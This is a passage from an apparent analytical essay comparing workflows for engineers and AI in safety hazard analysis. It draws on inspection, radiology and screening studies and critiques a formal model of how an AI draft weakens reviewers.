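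If the phi values from the first two studies (0.26 to 0.41) applied to the engineer and the AI, between 9.7% and 12.2% of hazards would remain unfound, and the AI would add 3 to 5 hazards per 100. This is only a rough guide, because the participants in these studies judged items they were given. Hazard analysts have to think of the items themselves, so the overlap may differ.

The high correlation between models is a reason not to replace the engineer with a second AI. Two AIs that each find 65 hazards would together find only about 74 at φ = 0.60, fewer than the engineer alone. A second engineer could be worth more than the AI, but would cost far more. Two engineers who each find 85 hazards would together miss 8.6% even at φ = 0.5, less than the engineer and the AI would miss at φ = 0.3.

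### Second inspectors and automated aids

Industrial inspection shows how hard it is to keep two checks separate. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied inspectors who use methods such as ultrasound to look for defects in components without damaging them. A German nuclear safety standard requires the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently. In practice, the two inspectors often know each other and the results of earlier inspections. Practitioners in other industries told Bertović that the second check is often a supervisor reading the report.

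She expected people to put in less effort when they shared responsibility, an effect that psychologists call social loafing. In her first experiment, 29 trainees and researchers examined 20 ultrasonic images containing 37 signs of possible defects. Each did the task twice, once believing that they worked alone and once believing that a partner would repeat the work. The two conditions did not differ significantly, and participants missed an average of one sign in each.

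In her second experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by another inspector. It contained 13 planted errors: three missed signs of defects, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Bertović told some participants that the inspector was very experienced. She expected them to check less carefully, but they did not. Participants in both groups found more defects than the report listed and removed false alarms, though they made as many sizing errors as the supposed inspector.

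These results are encouraging, but the report was so poor that participants could see they needed to check it. Bertović had meant to plant only nine errors and discovered the others afterwards. A good report with one serious omission would be a harder test, and closer to what engineers will face as AI drafts improve. Bertović also cites earlier experiments in which people monitored an automated system less carefully when they thought a partner was monitoring it too.

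Her third experiment replaced the inspector with an automated aid. The 68 trainees in the analysis checked its report on seven images with 36 signs of defects. They accepted about half of the report's seven planted errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. Bertović had told some trainees that the aid was "almost always correct" and others that it was "not always correct", but this made no difference.

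The trainees raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correctly sized defects from 94% to 86%, because many changed sizes that the aid had got right. Bertović suspects that some misunderstood the sizing rule or mishandled the spreadsheet. No group worked without the aid, so the experiment cannot show how many of the accepted errors the trainees would have made anyway.

Even so, a person who checks a finished report cannot count as a second independent analyst. On average, the trainees corrected only 1.25 of the three defects the aid missed. Two engineers who review the same AI draft are not independent of each other either, because both start from its omissions. In a flight-simulation experiment that Bertović describes, two-person crews were no better than single operators at avoiding errors caused by relying on automation. She recommends that second inspectors not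 know who the first inspector was or what that person found or decided, and that they examine more than the areas already suspected of having a defect.

Her experiments are closer to engineering analysis than most of the medical evidence is. But most participants were trainees, and they searched images using a fixed threshold, whereas an engineer looking for hazards has no image to search.

### Merging the two lists

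The redundancy calculation assumes that every real hazard on either list reaches the final list. The person merging the lists must first decide which entries describe the same hazard. An example from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted hazard analysis in the car industry, shows why this is difficult. The expert's entry describes a car that unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the AI's describes a car that unexpectedly accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front.

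The two entries could reasonably be treated as duplicates because they describe the same malfunction and the same collision, but it is safer to link them and keep every detail from both until someone has rated the risk. If the merged list keeps only the AI's wording, it loses the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can avoid the crash and therefore how high the risk rating should be.

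Entries that appear only on the AI's list are the reason for running a parallel analysis, but they also include its false alarms. In Lee and colleagues' HAZOP study, at most 37% of the AI's scenarios were valid. At that rate, an AI that found 65 real hazards would produce about 176 entries, 111 of them false. Someone would have to sort through these entries to gain 5 to 10 hazards that the engineer had missed. Radpour regards false alarms as minor compared with a missed hazard. That is true of any one false alarm, but a reviewer who has rejected 50 in a row may reject the next real hazard too. At φ = 0.3, the AI adds only about two hazards if the reviewer wrongly rejects half of the new ones.

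A team that deletes every entry that only the AI found gains nothing from the AI. Such an entry may well be right, as were some of the links that Raeisdanaei and colleagues' model added to the STPA handbook's examples.

Severity ratings need a different approach because a team can keep two hazards but has to settle on one rating. Choosing the more confident analyst's rating may not help. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between a person's answer and a model's, mostly by comparing confidence. Always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy by more than ten points. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. Until the team resolves a disagreement, keeping the higher severity rating is the cautious option, although it may lead to unnecessary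 safeguards.

Agreement can mislead as well. If the design document wrongly states that the drain can carry away any overflow, the engineer and the AI may both rate the overfill as minor. The person merging the lists sees two matching ratings and feels more certain, though both rest on the same false sentence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and gives a formula for the expected loss, where a lower loss means a better judgement:

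loss = 1/T + 2λτ/T²

Here τ is the precision of the AI's information, T is the total precision of the prior knowledge, the engineer's information and the AI's information, and λ is the overlap between the engineer's information and the AI's. Suppose the prior has precision 1 and the engineer's and the AI's information each have precision 2. The engineer alone has a loss of 1/3, or 0.33. With no overlap, adding the AI reduces the loss to 1/5, or 0.20. With complete overlap (λ = 1), an engineer who still counts the AI as separate evidence has a loss of 0.20 + 4/25 = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.33 from ignoring the AI.

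Engineers who merge their own list with the AI's may also favour one of them, either by defending their own entries and dismissing the rest or by trusting the AI too much. The same person can make both mistakes. In Bertović's experiment with the automated aid, 41 of the 68 trainees accepted at least two of the aid's errors and also changed something it had got right. Having an AI merge the lists doesn't solve the problem, since it may replace the engineer's specific entries with general ones.

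A team can limit this bias by putting both lists in the same format, hiding who wrote each entry, and asking someone who wrote neither list to merge them. It can also require a written reason for every deletion. In the German nuclear inspections, the two inspectors discuss their results until they largely agree, so each can defend a finding that the other missed. When one analyst is an AI, the team should ask an engineer to argue for each entry that appears only on the AI's list before anyone deletes it.

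## The case for dividing the work between engineer and AI

In parallel analysis, the engineer and the AI each cover the whole system, so they duplicate most of the work. Dividing the work avoids this by giving each task or case to only one of them. Supporters also expect better analyses, because the AI takes the tasks it does well and the engineer has more time for the rest. The drawback is the loss of redundancy. If only the AI examines a tank's valve, nobody else will notice what it misses.

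### Deciding what to hand over

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the division of tasks between the two function allocation. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. On this view, an engineer should imagine how a tank could overflow, and a machine should calculate how long that would take.

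Parts of Fitts's list are out of date. He credited people with better long-term memory than machines, but a language model has been trained on more accident reports than any engineer could read.

The list also assigns each task wholly to one side. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from the person doing everything to the machine acting without consulting anyone. For the tank, an AI could collect incident reports by itself, suggest causes for the engineer to edit, and have no part in choosing safeguards. The paper advises designers to judge an allocation first by its effect on the people still involved, including their workload and awareness of what is going on.

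Dekker and Woods objected in 2002 that allocation lists assume a machine can take over one task without changing the others. In practice, an engineer who no longer writes the FMEA table has to check it instead, and writing it may have been when they did some of their best thinking.

### Leaving the reasoning to the engineer

The most cautious division is Siddique's Tool Augmentation, which leaves the AI only the paperwork. The AI suggests no hazards, so it can neither anchor the engineer's search nor extend it. An engineer who would find 85 of 100 hazards alone will still find 85, unless they use the time saved on paperwork to look for more.

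Those hours could be considerable. *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, a webinar announcement from the process safety company Kenexis, describes recording a HAZOP meeting, transcribing it automatically and having a language model turn the transcript into the study's documentation. Kenexis claims that in a case study this cut the time by more than 50% and produced a report at least as good as before. This is a vendor's claim about its own method, and the announcement gives no measurements of quality.

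Quality matters here because writing minutes involves decisions about safety. Suppose an operator tells the tank's HAZOP team that the high-level alarm works except when the controller is off for maintenance. A model that shortens this to "Safeguard: high-level alarm" removes the exception, which is when a driver's second delivery could overfill the tank. A model that merges duplicates might combine the stuck sensor with the second delivery because both cause an overflow. The team might then add a safeguard against the sensor fault but not the delivery. Even updating a reference to a standard can cause trouble if the new edition requires more frequent tests than the engineer's calculation assumed.

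These examples are hypothetical, but they suggest how to divide the work. Ordinary software can check whether every cross-reference leads to an existing entry. Only someone who was in the meeting can check whether a summary kept the operator's exception, so that person needs to approve the entry with the transcript at hand. Siddique's model allows for errors of this kind at the boundary between tasks.

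### Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right

A team can also divide the work by case. The engineer and the AI do the same task, such as rating severity, but on different entries. A deferral rule decides who gets each one. In its simplest form, the AI gets case x if:

a(x) + c > h(x)

Here a(x) is the probability that the AI is right about the case, h(x) is the probability that the engineer is right, and c is the loss of accuracy the team will accept to save the engineer's time. If lives depend on the rating, c should be zero.

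Suppose a team has 100 severity ratings to make, 60 of them routine and 40 unusual. The AI gets 95% of the routine ratings right but only 50% of the unusual ones. The engineer gets 85% of the routine ratings right and 80% of the unusual ones. These rates are invented, and c is zero.

| Who rates the cases | Routine ratings correct (of 60) | Unusual ratings correct (of 40) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
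| AI alone | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Engineer alone | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| Divided, every case sorted correctly | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Divided, a quarter of each type sorted wrongly | 55.5 | 29 | 84.5 |

When the rule sorts every case correctly, the team beats both the engineer and the AI, and the engineer rates 40 cases instead of 100. When the rule sends a quarter of each type to the wrong party, most of the gain disappears. When it sends a third, the team does no better than the engineer alone. Most of the loss comes from unusual cases that go to the AI, so misclassifying an unusual case as routine does more harm than the reverse.

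*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that a team that follows whoever is more confident, the engineer or the AI, can do worse than the weaker of the two would alone. This can happen even if both are well calibrated, meaning that whatever they call 80% likely turns out true 80% of the time. According to the theorem, a fixed rule for combining their probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the weaker party, whatever the pattern of errors, only if it in effect always follows the same party. The other party can decide only the "obvious" cases, and high confidence is not enough to make a case obvious. A team can still gain from dividing cases if it knows more about its own situation, such as which kinds of case its engineers and its AI get wrong.

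Deferral also requires a list of cases to divide, so it suits rating, sorting and inspection, where the entries or images already exist. If nobody has thought of the driver's second delivery yet, a rule cannot assign it to the engineer.

### Letting the estimates set the order

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. They used those estimates to decide who goes first, though the person always makes the final decision. If the estimates favour the person, they give their answer before seeing the AI's. If the estimates favour the AI, the person sees its suggestion straight away, so any anchoring should pull them towards the better answer.

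The system has to estimate how likely a person is to judge a new case correctly. In the experiments, participants used five facts about someone, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The system inferred the rules they seemed to be using, and the participant corrected these rules. For each new case, the system applied the corrected rules to ten similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules were right, giving more weight to closer matches.

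In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy (r = 0.48). When only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone. Ma and colleagues found that people's own confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so it was no help in making this choice.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants. The AI alone was right 70% of the time, and people alone were right 72% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence also scored 72%, but those with the adaptive order scored almost 77%. Just over half of the adaptive group said they thought harder when they had to answer first. However, no group answered first in every case, so the gain may come simply from answering first rather than from adapting the order.

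Engineers would find these estimates hard to obtain. The method needs a stock of similar cases with known answers, and each engineer would have to rate a batch of them alone. A company might manage this for a component it has used for decades, but not for a new kind of robot.

### What happens when experts get the AI's prediction

A large experiment in which experts made poor use of AI help supports the case for dividing the work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the assessments against the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because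 most of these diseases have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though their answers moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve the diagnoses, so the radiologists had something to add.

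Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how people combine the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 both to their own evidence (d) and to what the AI's prediction adds to it (b). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view (b < d). They also showed correlation neglect by treating its prediction as independent of their own view, although both were based on the same X-ray.

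In a hypothetical case, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's prediction would count for 4 to 1 on its own, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap multiplies the two and gets 12 to 1, or 92%. But the AI's prediction is based largely on the same shadow and adds only 1.5 to 1, so the correct result is 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Correlation neglect can make the AI's help harmful, whereas underweighting the AI would only waste some of its value.

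The researchers then calculated the best way to allocate cases, given the AI's prediction, the cost of errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Radiologists with AI help would have been the best choice far more often if they had correctly combined the prediction with their own reading of the case. Training them to do this might therefore change the best allocation. The result also depends on letting an AI decide some cases alone, which is not possible when engineers must sign off every hazard.

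### Choosing an allocation from one measured curve

Testing every possible way of dividing cases between people and AI would take too many experiments. For yes-or-no judgements, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid this by measuring one curve, V(x), which is how often people are right after seeing that the AI puts the probability of "yes" at x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so it should decide the cases where that probability is higher than V(x).

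For example, suppose the AI is 95% sure that a statement is true, and people who see this figure are right 90% of the time. The AI should decide, because people are overruling it too often. If the AI is only 60% sure and people are then right 75% of the time, a person should decide.

The researchers tested the method with people recruited online to check whether statements were true. They estimated the curve, used it to predict the accuracy of five allocations, and then ran all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best allocation let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its estimate. Hiding the estimate on those cases made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases.

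They also tested what to do when a person must make every decision, which is closer to safety engineering. In that case, showing people the AI's estimate was clearly better than hiding it. A signal with three settings, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. This result differs from the one with radiologists, so we shouldn't assume that either will hold for engineers.

A team can also use the curve to predict the effect of a better AI without testing people again. The experiment used GPT-4o, and in an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best allocation would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. It would be hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, so the better AI would remove most of the benefit of involving people in this task.

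The method assumes that V(x) stays the same when the allocation changes. This assumption can fail if people and the AI rely on the same information. In the fact-checking experiment, their assessments were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20). The correlation may be much higher when an engineer and an AI read the same design document, so a team would need to test the predicted allocation on its own cases, as the researchers did.

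### A trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested dividing the work in routine use, with more than 100,000 women. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other arm, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists in this arm saw the AI's score and, for the higher scores, its marks on suspicious areas.

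Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI arm, and the false-positive rates were nearly the same, at 1.5% in the AI arm and 1.4% in the standard arm.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed. Gommers and colleagues therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. In *The Lancet* in 2026, they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI arm met the trial's preset test for being no worse than the standard arm. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the standard arm, and specificity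 was the same in both.

MASAI is stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments because it measured missed cancers in real patients. It doesn't show that dividing the readings caused the improvement, because the radiologists in the AI arm also saw the AI's marks. A similar division of work would suit engineering better than full automation. One engineer could review every hazard entry, and a second could review those that the AI scores as most dangerous. But an overlooked hazard may stay hidden for decades, whereas most cancers missed in screening are found within two years.

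### Ultrasonic inspection

Inspectors of aircraft parts already have to choose how to divide their work with AI. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels for sharing the analysis of ultrasonic scans.

| Level | What the AI does | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Examines all the data |
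| 1 | Highlights suspicious areas | Examines all the data and decides |
| 2 | Decides where two models agree, or where one model is confident | Decides the remaining areas |
| 3 | Uses a third model to settle disagreements | Supervises and can overrule |
| 4 | Decides everything | Inspects nothing |

The researchers tried Levels 1 to 3 on two carbon-fibre parts that contained 36 artificial defects. One model analyzed the scans from above, and another analyzed cross-sections. At Level 2, the two models agreed on 33 of the defects. They disagreed on 14 areas, which contained the other three defects and some false alarms. An inspector would have to look only at those areas. The researchers had no inspectors review them, so they did not measure how many defects a person would confirm or how much time the division would save.

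At Level 2, a defect that both models miss never reaches the inspector. Tunukovic and colleagues argue that agreement between the models is trustworthy because they learned from different data and examine different views. However, the same software had removed the echo of the part's back wall from the scans both models received. The researchers acknowledge that this step can erase part of the signal from a defect close to the wall. One model missed two such defects. The other caught them, but both could miss a fainter defect in the same place.

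The US Air Force has divided some aircraft inspection work between people and algorithms since 2004. Lindgren (2023), in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, describes the search for cracks in a wing beam of the C-130 transport aircraft. Field teams collected the ultrasonic data and checked its quality, algorithms looked for signs of cracks, and an engineer made the final decision on anything the algorithms flagged. The developers refined the algorithms on more than 2,000 sample inspections and measured how reliably the whole process detected cracks before anyone relied on it.

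An early interface for part of the C-130 fleet showed inspectors little more than a red or green light, and they immediately asked why the algorithm had made each call. The developers added the reasons for each call and a warning when the data were too poor to judge. Some unusual combinations of structure and fastener still caused false alarms, so inspectors learned to recognise these cases in the raw data.

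Lindgren wants people to stay involved because statistical methods tend to dismiss rare signals, and a rare signal may be a large crack. Human review can catch such a signal only if the algorithm doesn't screen it out before an engineer sees it. The Air Force's tool for composite panels partly addresses this by flagging unexpected features as well as likely defects, and it lets inspectors add any it missed.

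The Air Force could measure missed cracks because it can build test pieces with known cracks. A hazard analysis team can plant known hazards in a test case, but it can't be sure that these resemble the hazards it would overlook.

### When people see only the hard cases

The main objection to dividing cases between engineer and AI is its effect on the engineer. An engineer who rates only the unusual hazards no longer sees normal systems, and so may not notice how an unusual one differs. The engineer also gets less practice, and Tunukovic and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on automation became worse at doing the task by hand.

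This would make the estimates behind a deferral rule less reliable, because teams usually measure engineers' accuracy while they still handle every kind of case. In the example with 100 ratings, the engineer got 80% of the unusual ones right. If that accuracy fell to 65% after a year of rating only unusual cases, the team would get 57 + 26 = 83 right even with perfect sorting, the same number the engineer got right alone at the start. The team might not notice the decline, since its deferral rule would still use the old figure.

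Supporters reply that the team can keep giving engineers ordinary work. Tunukovic and colleagues suggest that people periodically audit the AI's decisions, including those on which the models agreed. In the same example, the engineer could rate 6 of the AI's 60 routine cases, chosen at random, before seeing its answers. They would then rate 46 cases instead of 40, still fewer than half. Comparing the engineer's ratings with the AI's would also show, over time, whether the AI still rated routine cases as well as the rule assumed. The team would need unusual cases with known answers to check the engineer's own 80%.

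Random samples restore less context in a hazard analysis, where the cases depend on each other. If the AI analyses a tank's sensor and valve while the engineer analyses the controller, each part may look safe. But the controller averages the level over a full minute, which is dangerous only because of how fast the tank fills and how long the valve takes to close. A team that divides the work by component therefore still needs an engineer to analyse the whole system.

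## A formal model that compares the four workflows

Supporters of the four workflows disagree mostly about quantities, such as how much an engineer overlooks after reading a draft and how much time is left for searching. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique puts these quantities into four formulas, one for each workflow. With values he assumed rather than measured, the formulas give a hazard detection rate of 90% for the human-first workflow, 85% for an engineer working alone, and 68% for the AI-first workflow. Some of his results also depend on arithmetic errors or uneven comparisons.

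### How a draft weakens the reviewer

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five kinds: domain knowledge, standards expertise, operational experience, contextual understanding and judgement. For the tank, domain knowledge covers how valves jam and vapour ignites, and standards expertise covers which safeguards the rules require. An engineer with operational experience knows that drivers sometimes start a second delivery. The engineer uses contextual understanding to recognise that an overflow is worse beside a busy road than in an empty yard, and judgement to decide which possible failures deserve more work. Siddique thinks language models are good at standards and documentation, so in Tool Augmentation he gives them only that work.

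The formulas represent each analyst by a single number, recall, instead of using the five kinds separately. They then reduce the engineer's recall to account for the competence shadow. Siddique describes four mechanisms behind the shadow and gives each a factor between 0 and 1, the share of the engineer's ability that remains.

| Mechanism | Effect on an engineer who reviews an AI draft | Symbol | Assumed value |
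|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft's categories limit which failures come to mind | α | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking entries leaves less effort for finding missing ones | β | 0.3 |
| Doubt | The engineer drops some findings because the AI lacks them | η | 0.7 |
| Lost time | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft came quickly | γ | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four factors (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) and gets about 0.10. The reviewer therefore has about a tenth of the usual chance of finding a hazard that the draft omits. He says the values represent a moderate shadow and fit earlier research on automation bias, but acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

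### The four formulas

Each of the four formulas gives the share of real hazards that the final analysis includes. H is the recall of an engineer working alone (0.85), A is the recall of the AI working alone (0.65), and k is the number of engineers.

For the AI-first workflow, the formula is:

AI-first = A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − α × β × η × γ × H)^k]

In the system with 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and the reviewer keeps them all. An engineer working at full ability would find about 30 of the other 35. A reviewer with a tenth of that ability finds 3, so the final analysis contains 68.

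Siddique also adds the mechanisms one at a time. With no shadow, the team would find 95 hazards. Adding framing lowers this to 89, then attention lowers it to 72, doubt to 70 and lost time to 68. Attention lowers the count most because it has the smallest factor. If framing were the only mechanism, the AI-first team would still beat the engineer alone. The team would find 86 hazards with only doubt, 83 with only lost time and 74 with only attention. Attention and lost time both depend on the hours available for searching, which a manager can protect more easily than an engineer's imagination.

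For parallel analysis, Siddique allows for blind spots that everyone shares:

parallel = 1 − ρ × s − (1 − ρ) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A)

Here ρ is the share of hazards that the analysts either all find or all miss (0.3), and s is the share of those that they all miss (0.4). They therefore all miss 12% of the hazards (0.3 × 0.4), however many people take part. Siddique assumes three engineers, who together with the AI find practically all the rest, so the team finds 88% of the hazards.

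For divided work, he considers only Tool Augmentation:

divided = H × (1 − ε × δ)

Here ε (0.03) is the probability of an error at the boundary between paperwork and reasoning, and δ (0.5) is the share of hazards that such an error affects. The result is 84%, slightly below the engineer alone, but the workflow saves 30% of the time spent on paperwork. If boundary errors become five times as likely, the formula gives 79%, though the paper reports 80%.

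For the human-first workflow, the formula is:

human-first = H + (1 − H) × u × (1 − r) × A

The symbol r is the degree to which the AI anchors on the engineer's analysis (0.3), and u is the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts (0.7). The engineer finds 85 hazards and misses 15. Without anchoring, the AI would find almost 10 of those 15. Anchoring reduces this to about 7, of which the engineer accepts about 5, so the final analysis contains about 90 hazards.

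The formulas give the workflows different numbers of engineers and apply time pressure to only one of them:

| Workflow | Printed result | Engineers | Time factor in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 68% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Divided (Tool Augmentation) | 84% | 1 | None |
| Engineer alone | 85% | 1 | None |
| Parallel | 88% | 3 | None |
| Human-first | 90% | 1 | None |

### Checking the results

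Siddique uses the AI-first formula to calculate how good the AI must be before this workflow matches the engineer alone. He prints an AI recall of 0.74. His own equation gives about 0.84:

H × (1 − α × β × η × γ) / (1 − α × β × η × γ × H) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.836

The difference matters to anyone who uses the threshold to choose a workflow, as Siddique suggests. With an AI that finds 74 hazards, the AI-first team finds 76, nine fewer than the engineer would find alone.

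The comparison between parallel and AI-first analysis is uneven because the parallel workflow has three engineers and the AI-first workflow has one. With one engineer, the parallel formula gives 84% of hazards found. With three engineers and no AI, it gives 88%, so the AI adds less than a fifth of one hazard in Siddique's example. His AI-first formula gives 73% for three engineers reviewing an AI draft. Parallel analysis therefore still finds more hazards than AI-first analysis when the teams are the same size, but its gain over the lone engineer comes from the two extra people.

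The figure of 84% for one engineer can't be right either. The merged list includes everything the engineer found, so it can't contain fewer than 85 hazards. The formula uses miss rates of 40% for hazards with shared blind spots and 15% for the others, so the engineer misses 22.5% overall instead of 15%. Lowering the miss rates for the other hazards until the engineer misses 15% overall and the AI 35% gives 87% for the pair. The phi formula for overlapping misses gives about 90% at φ = 0.3. One engineer and one AI in parallel would then do about as well as the printed human-first result, so the model gives little reason to prefer one workflow over the other.

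Time pressure changes the human-first result most. Siddique writes that this pressure applies to the engineer's first pass, but he leaves γ out of the formula. For parallel analysis he suggests a mild value of 0.85, reasoning that managers can see why separate analyses take time. If the same value applies to the human-first workflow, the engineer finds 72 hazards instead of 85, and the final result falls from 90% to 81%. That is below the 85% an unhurried engineer finds without AI, but well above what an equally hurried engineer finds without it. If managers cut the time as severely as Siddique assumes for AI-first work, human-first analysis finds only 67% of the hazards and loses its advantage.

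These reductions assume that findings fall in proportion to time. Engineers probably find the obvious hazards early, so the last hours of a search may add less than the first. If each hour of searching instead finds the same proportion of the remaining hazards, an engineer with a fraction t of the normal time misses 0.15^t of the hazards. With 85% of the time, the engineer finds 80 hazards, and the human-first result is 86%. The AI-first result rises only to 71%, because its reviewer spends 18% of the normal hours searching. AI-first stays far behind under either assumption, but whether a human-first team with reduced time does better than an engineer with the full time depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

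### When a better AI changes the ranking

AI-first analysis comes last in Siddique's table largely because he assumes the AI finds 65% of hazards. The next table changes only the AI and keeps his other values, including the three engineers in the parallel column.

| AI recall | AI-first | Divided | Parallel, three engineers | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
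| 85% | 86% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

AI-first overtakes the three engineers working in parallel when the AI's recall reaches about 87%, and it overtakes the human-first workflow at about 91%. The human-first workflow improves little as the AI gets better because the AI can add only the 15 hazards the engineer missed, it anchors on what the engineer wrote, and the engineer rejects 30% of what it finds. Even a perfect AI would raise the result only to 92%. An AI that finds 95 hazards by itself would outperform the human-first team, so the team would fail the test of beating both the engineer and the AI working alone.

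At that level, the engineer contributes almost nothing to an AI-first analysis either. The draft omits five hazards, and the engineer reviewing it has less than a 50% chance of finding one of them. A company might accept this for a car's seat heater, but hardly for a reactor, where one of the five could cause the worst accident the plant can have.

The table also assumes that engineers behave the same way whatever AI they use. If the AI reaches higher recall by writing longer lists, β falls. Engineers who know that the AI is usually right may also doubt themselves more, which lowers η. Both changes would raise the recall at which AI-first becomes the best workflow, though not by much, since an AI that good leaves few hazards for the reviewer to find.

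*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a similar shift for single judgements, which depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When this overlap is small, even a weak AI helps, and as AI improves the best arrangement moves from a team to the AI alone. With a medium overlap, a weak AI makes the person's judgement worse because they count shared evidence twice, so it is better to hide the AI's answer until the AI has improved. With a large overlap, the person should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. The paper's mathematics also implies that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, if the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources. A company could then keep using its measurement of overlap for some time after its measurement of the AI's recall was out of date.

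Siddique recommends that a company choose a workflow for each activity, according to the competence that activity requires, rather than one for the whole project. Under his formula, AI-first work could be reasonable for checking a design against a standard, where the AI may pass the threshold, but harmful for identifying how people might misuse a home-care robot.

### What the formulas leave out

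None of the four formulas counts false alarms, so an AI that listed every conceivable event would make the AI-first workflow look perfect. The formulas also weight every hazard equally, which matters more if the shadow hides some kinds of hazard more than others. Siddique expects it to hide failures that depend on context, and an average over 100 hazards cannot show this.

The AI-first formula also assumes that reviewers keep every correct AI finding, while the human-first formula assumes that engineers reject 30% of them. This difference favours AI-first, unlike the missing time factor. If reviewers wrongly deleted one in ten of the correct entries in a draft, AI-first recall would fall by 6.5 points, to about 61%. If engineers in the human-first workflow accepted every correct AI addition, recall would rise to 92%.

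The formula also assumes that human-first engineers keep all their own findings, although Siddique writes that doubt remains active when they revise their work. If the AI's misses were independent of the engineer's, about 30 of the engineer's 85 hazards would be absent from the AI's list. Deleting a tenth of those would remove three hazards, more than half the number the AI adds.

Siddique treats the engineer's and the AI's misses as independent in every formula except the parallel one. If the misses are correlated at φ = 0.3, the AI catches less of what the engineer missed, and human-first recall falls from 90% to 87%. At the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured in a different task, it falls to 86%. AI-first recall falls by less than one percentage point, because the engineer reviewing the AI's work adds little even when the misses are independent. Siddique's factor for an AI that anchors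 on the engineer may already account for part of this overlap.

Using a single correlation for a whole project is also a simplification. In Shi and colleagues' data, people often corrected the model on questions about deceptive alignment (AI systems that conceal their aims), while the model more often corrected people on bias and fairness. An engineer and an AI may overlap heavily on valve failures but hardly at all on the habits of delivery drivers. Byun and Wilder derive the exact conditions the correlation must meet for a team to outperform both its members, and find that current models do not naturally meet them in forecasting.

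### A theorem about choosing from a shortlist

Siddique assumes the shadow and calculates its consequences, whereas *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) proves what happens to a team when a person anchors on an algorithm's answer. The task has one right answer. The algorithm ranks all the options and shows the person its top few, and the person must pick one of those. An engineer would face this task after a spill if an AI shortlisted the likely causes of the overflow.

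Both parties rank the options with random errors. In the model that the researchers use for their proofs, the Mallows model, rankings become less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order:

probability of a ranking ∝ exp(−accuracy × number of wrongly ordered pairs)

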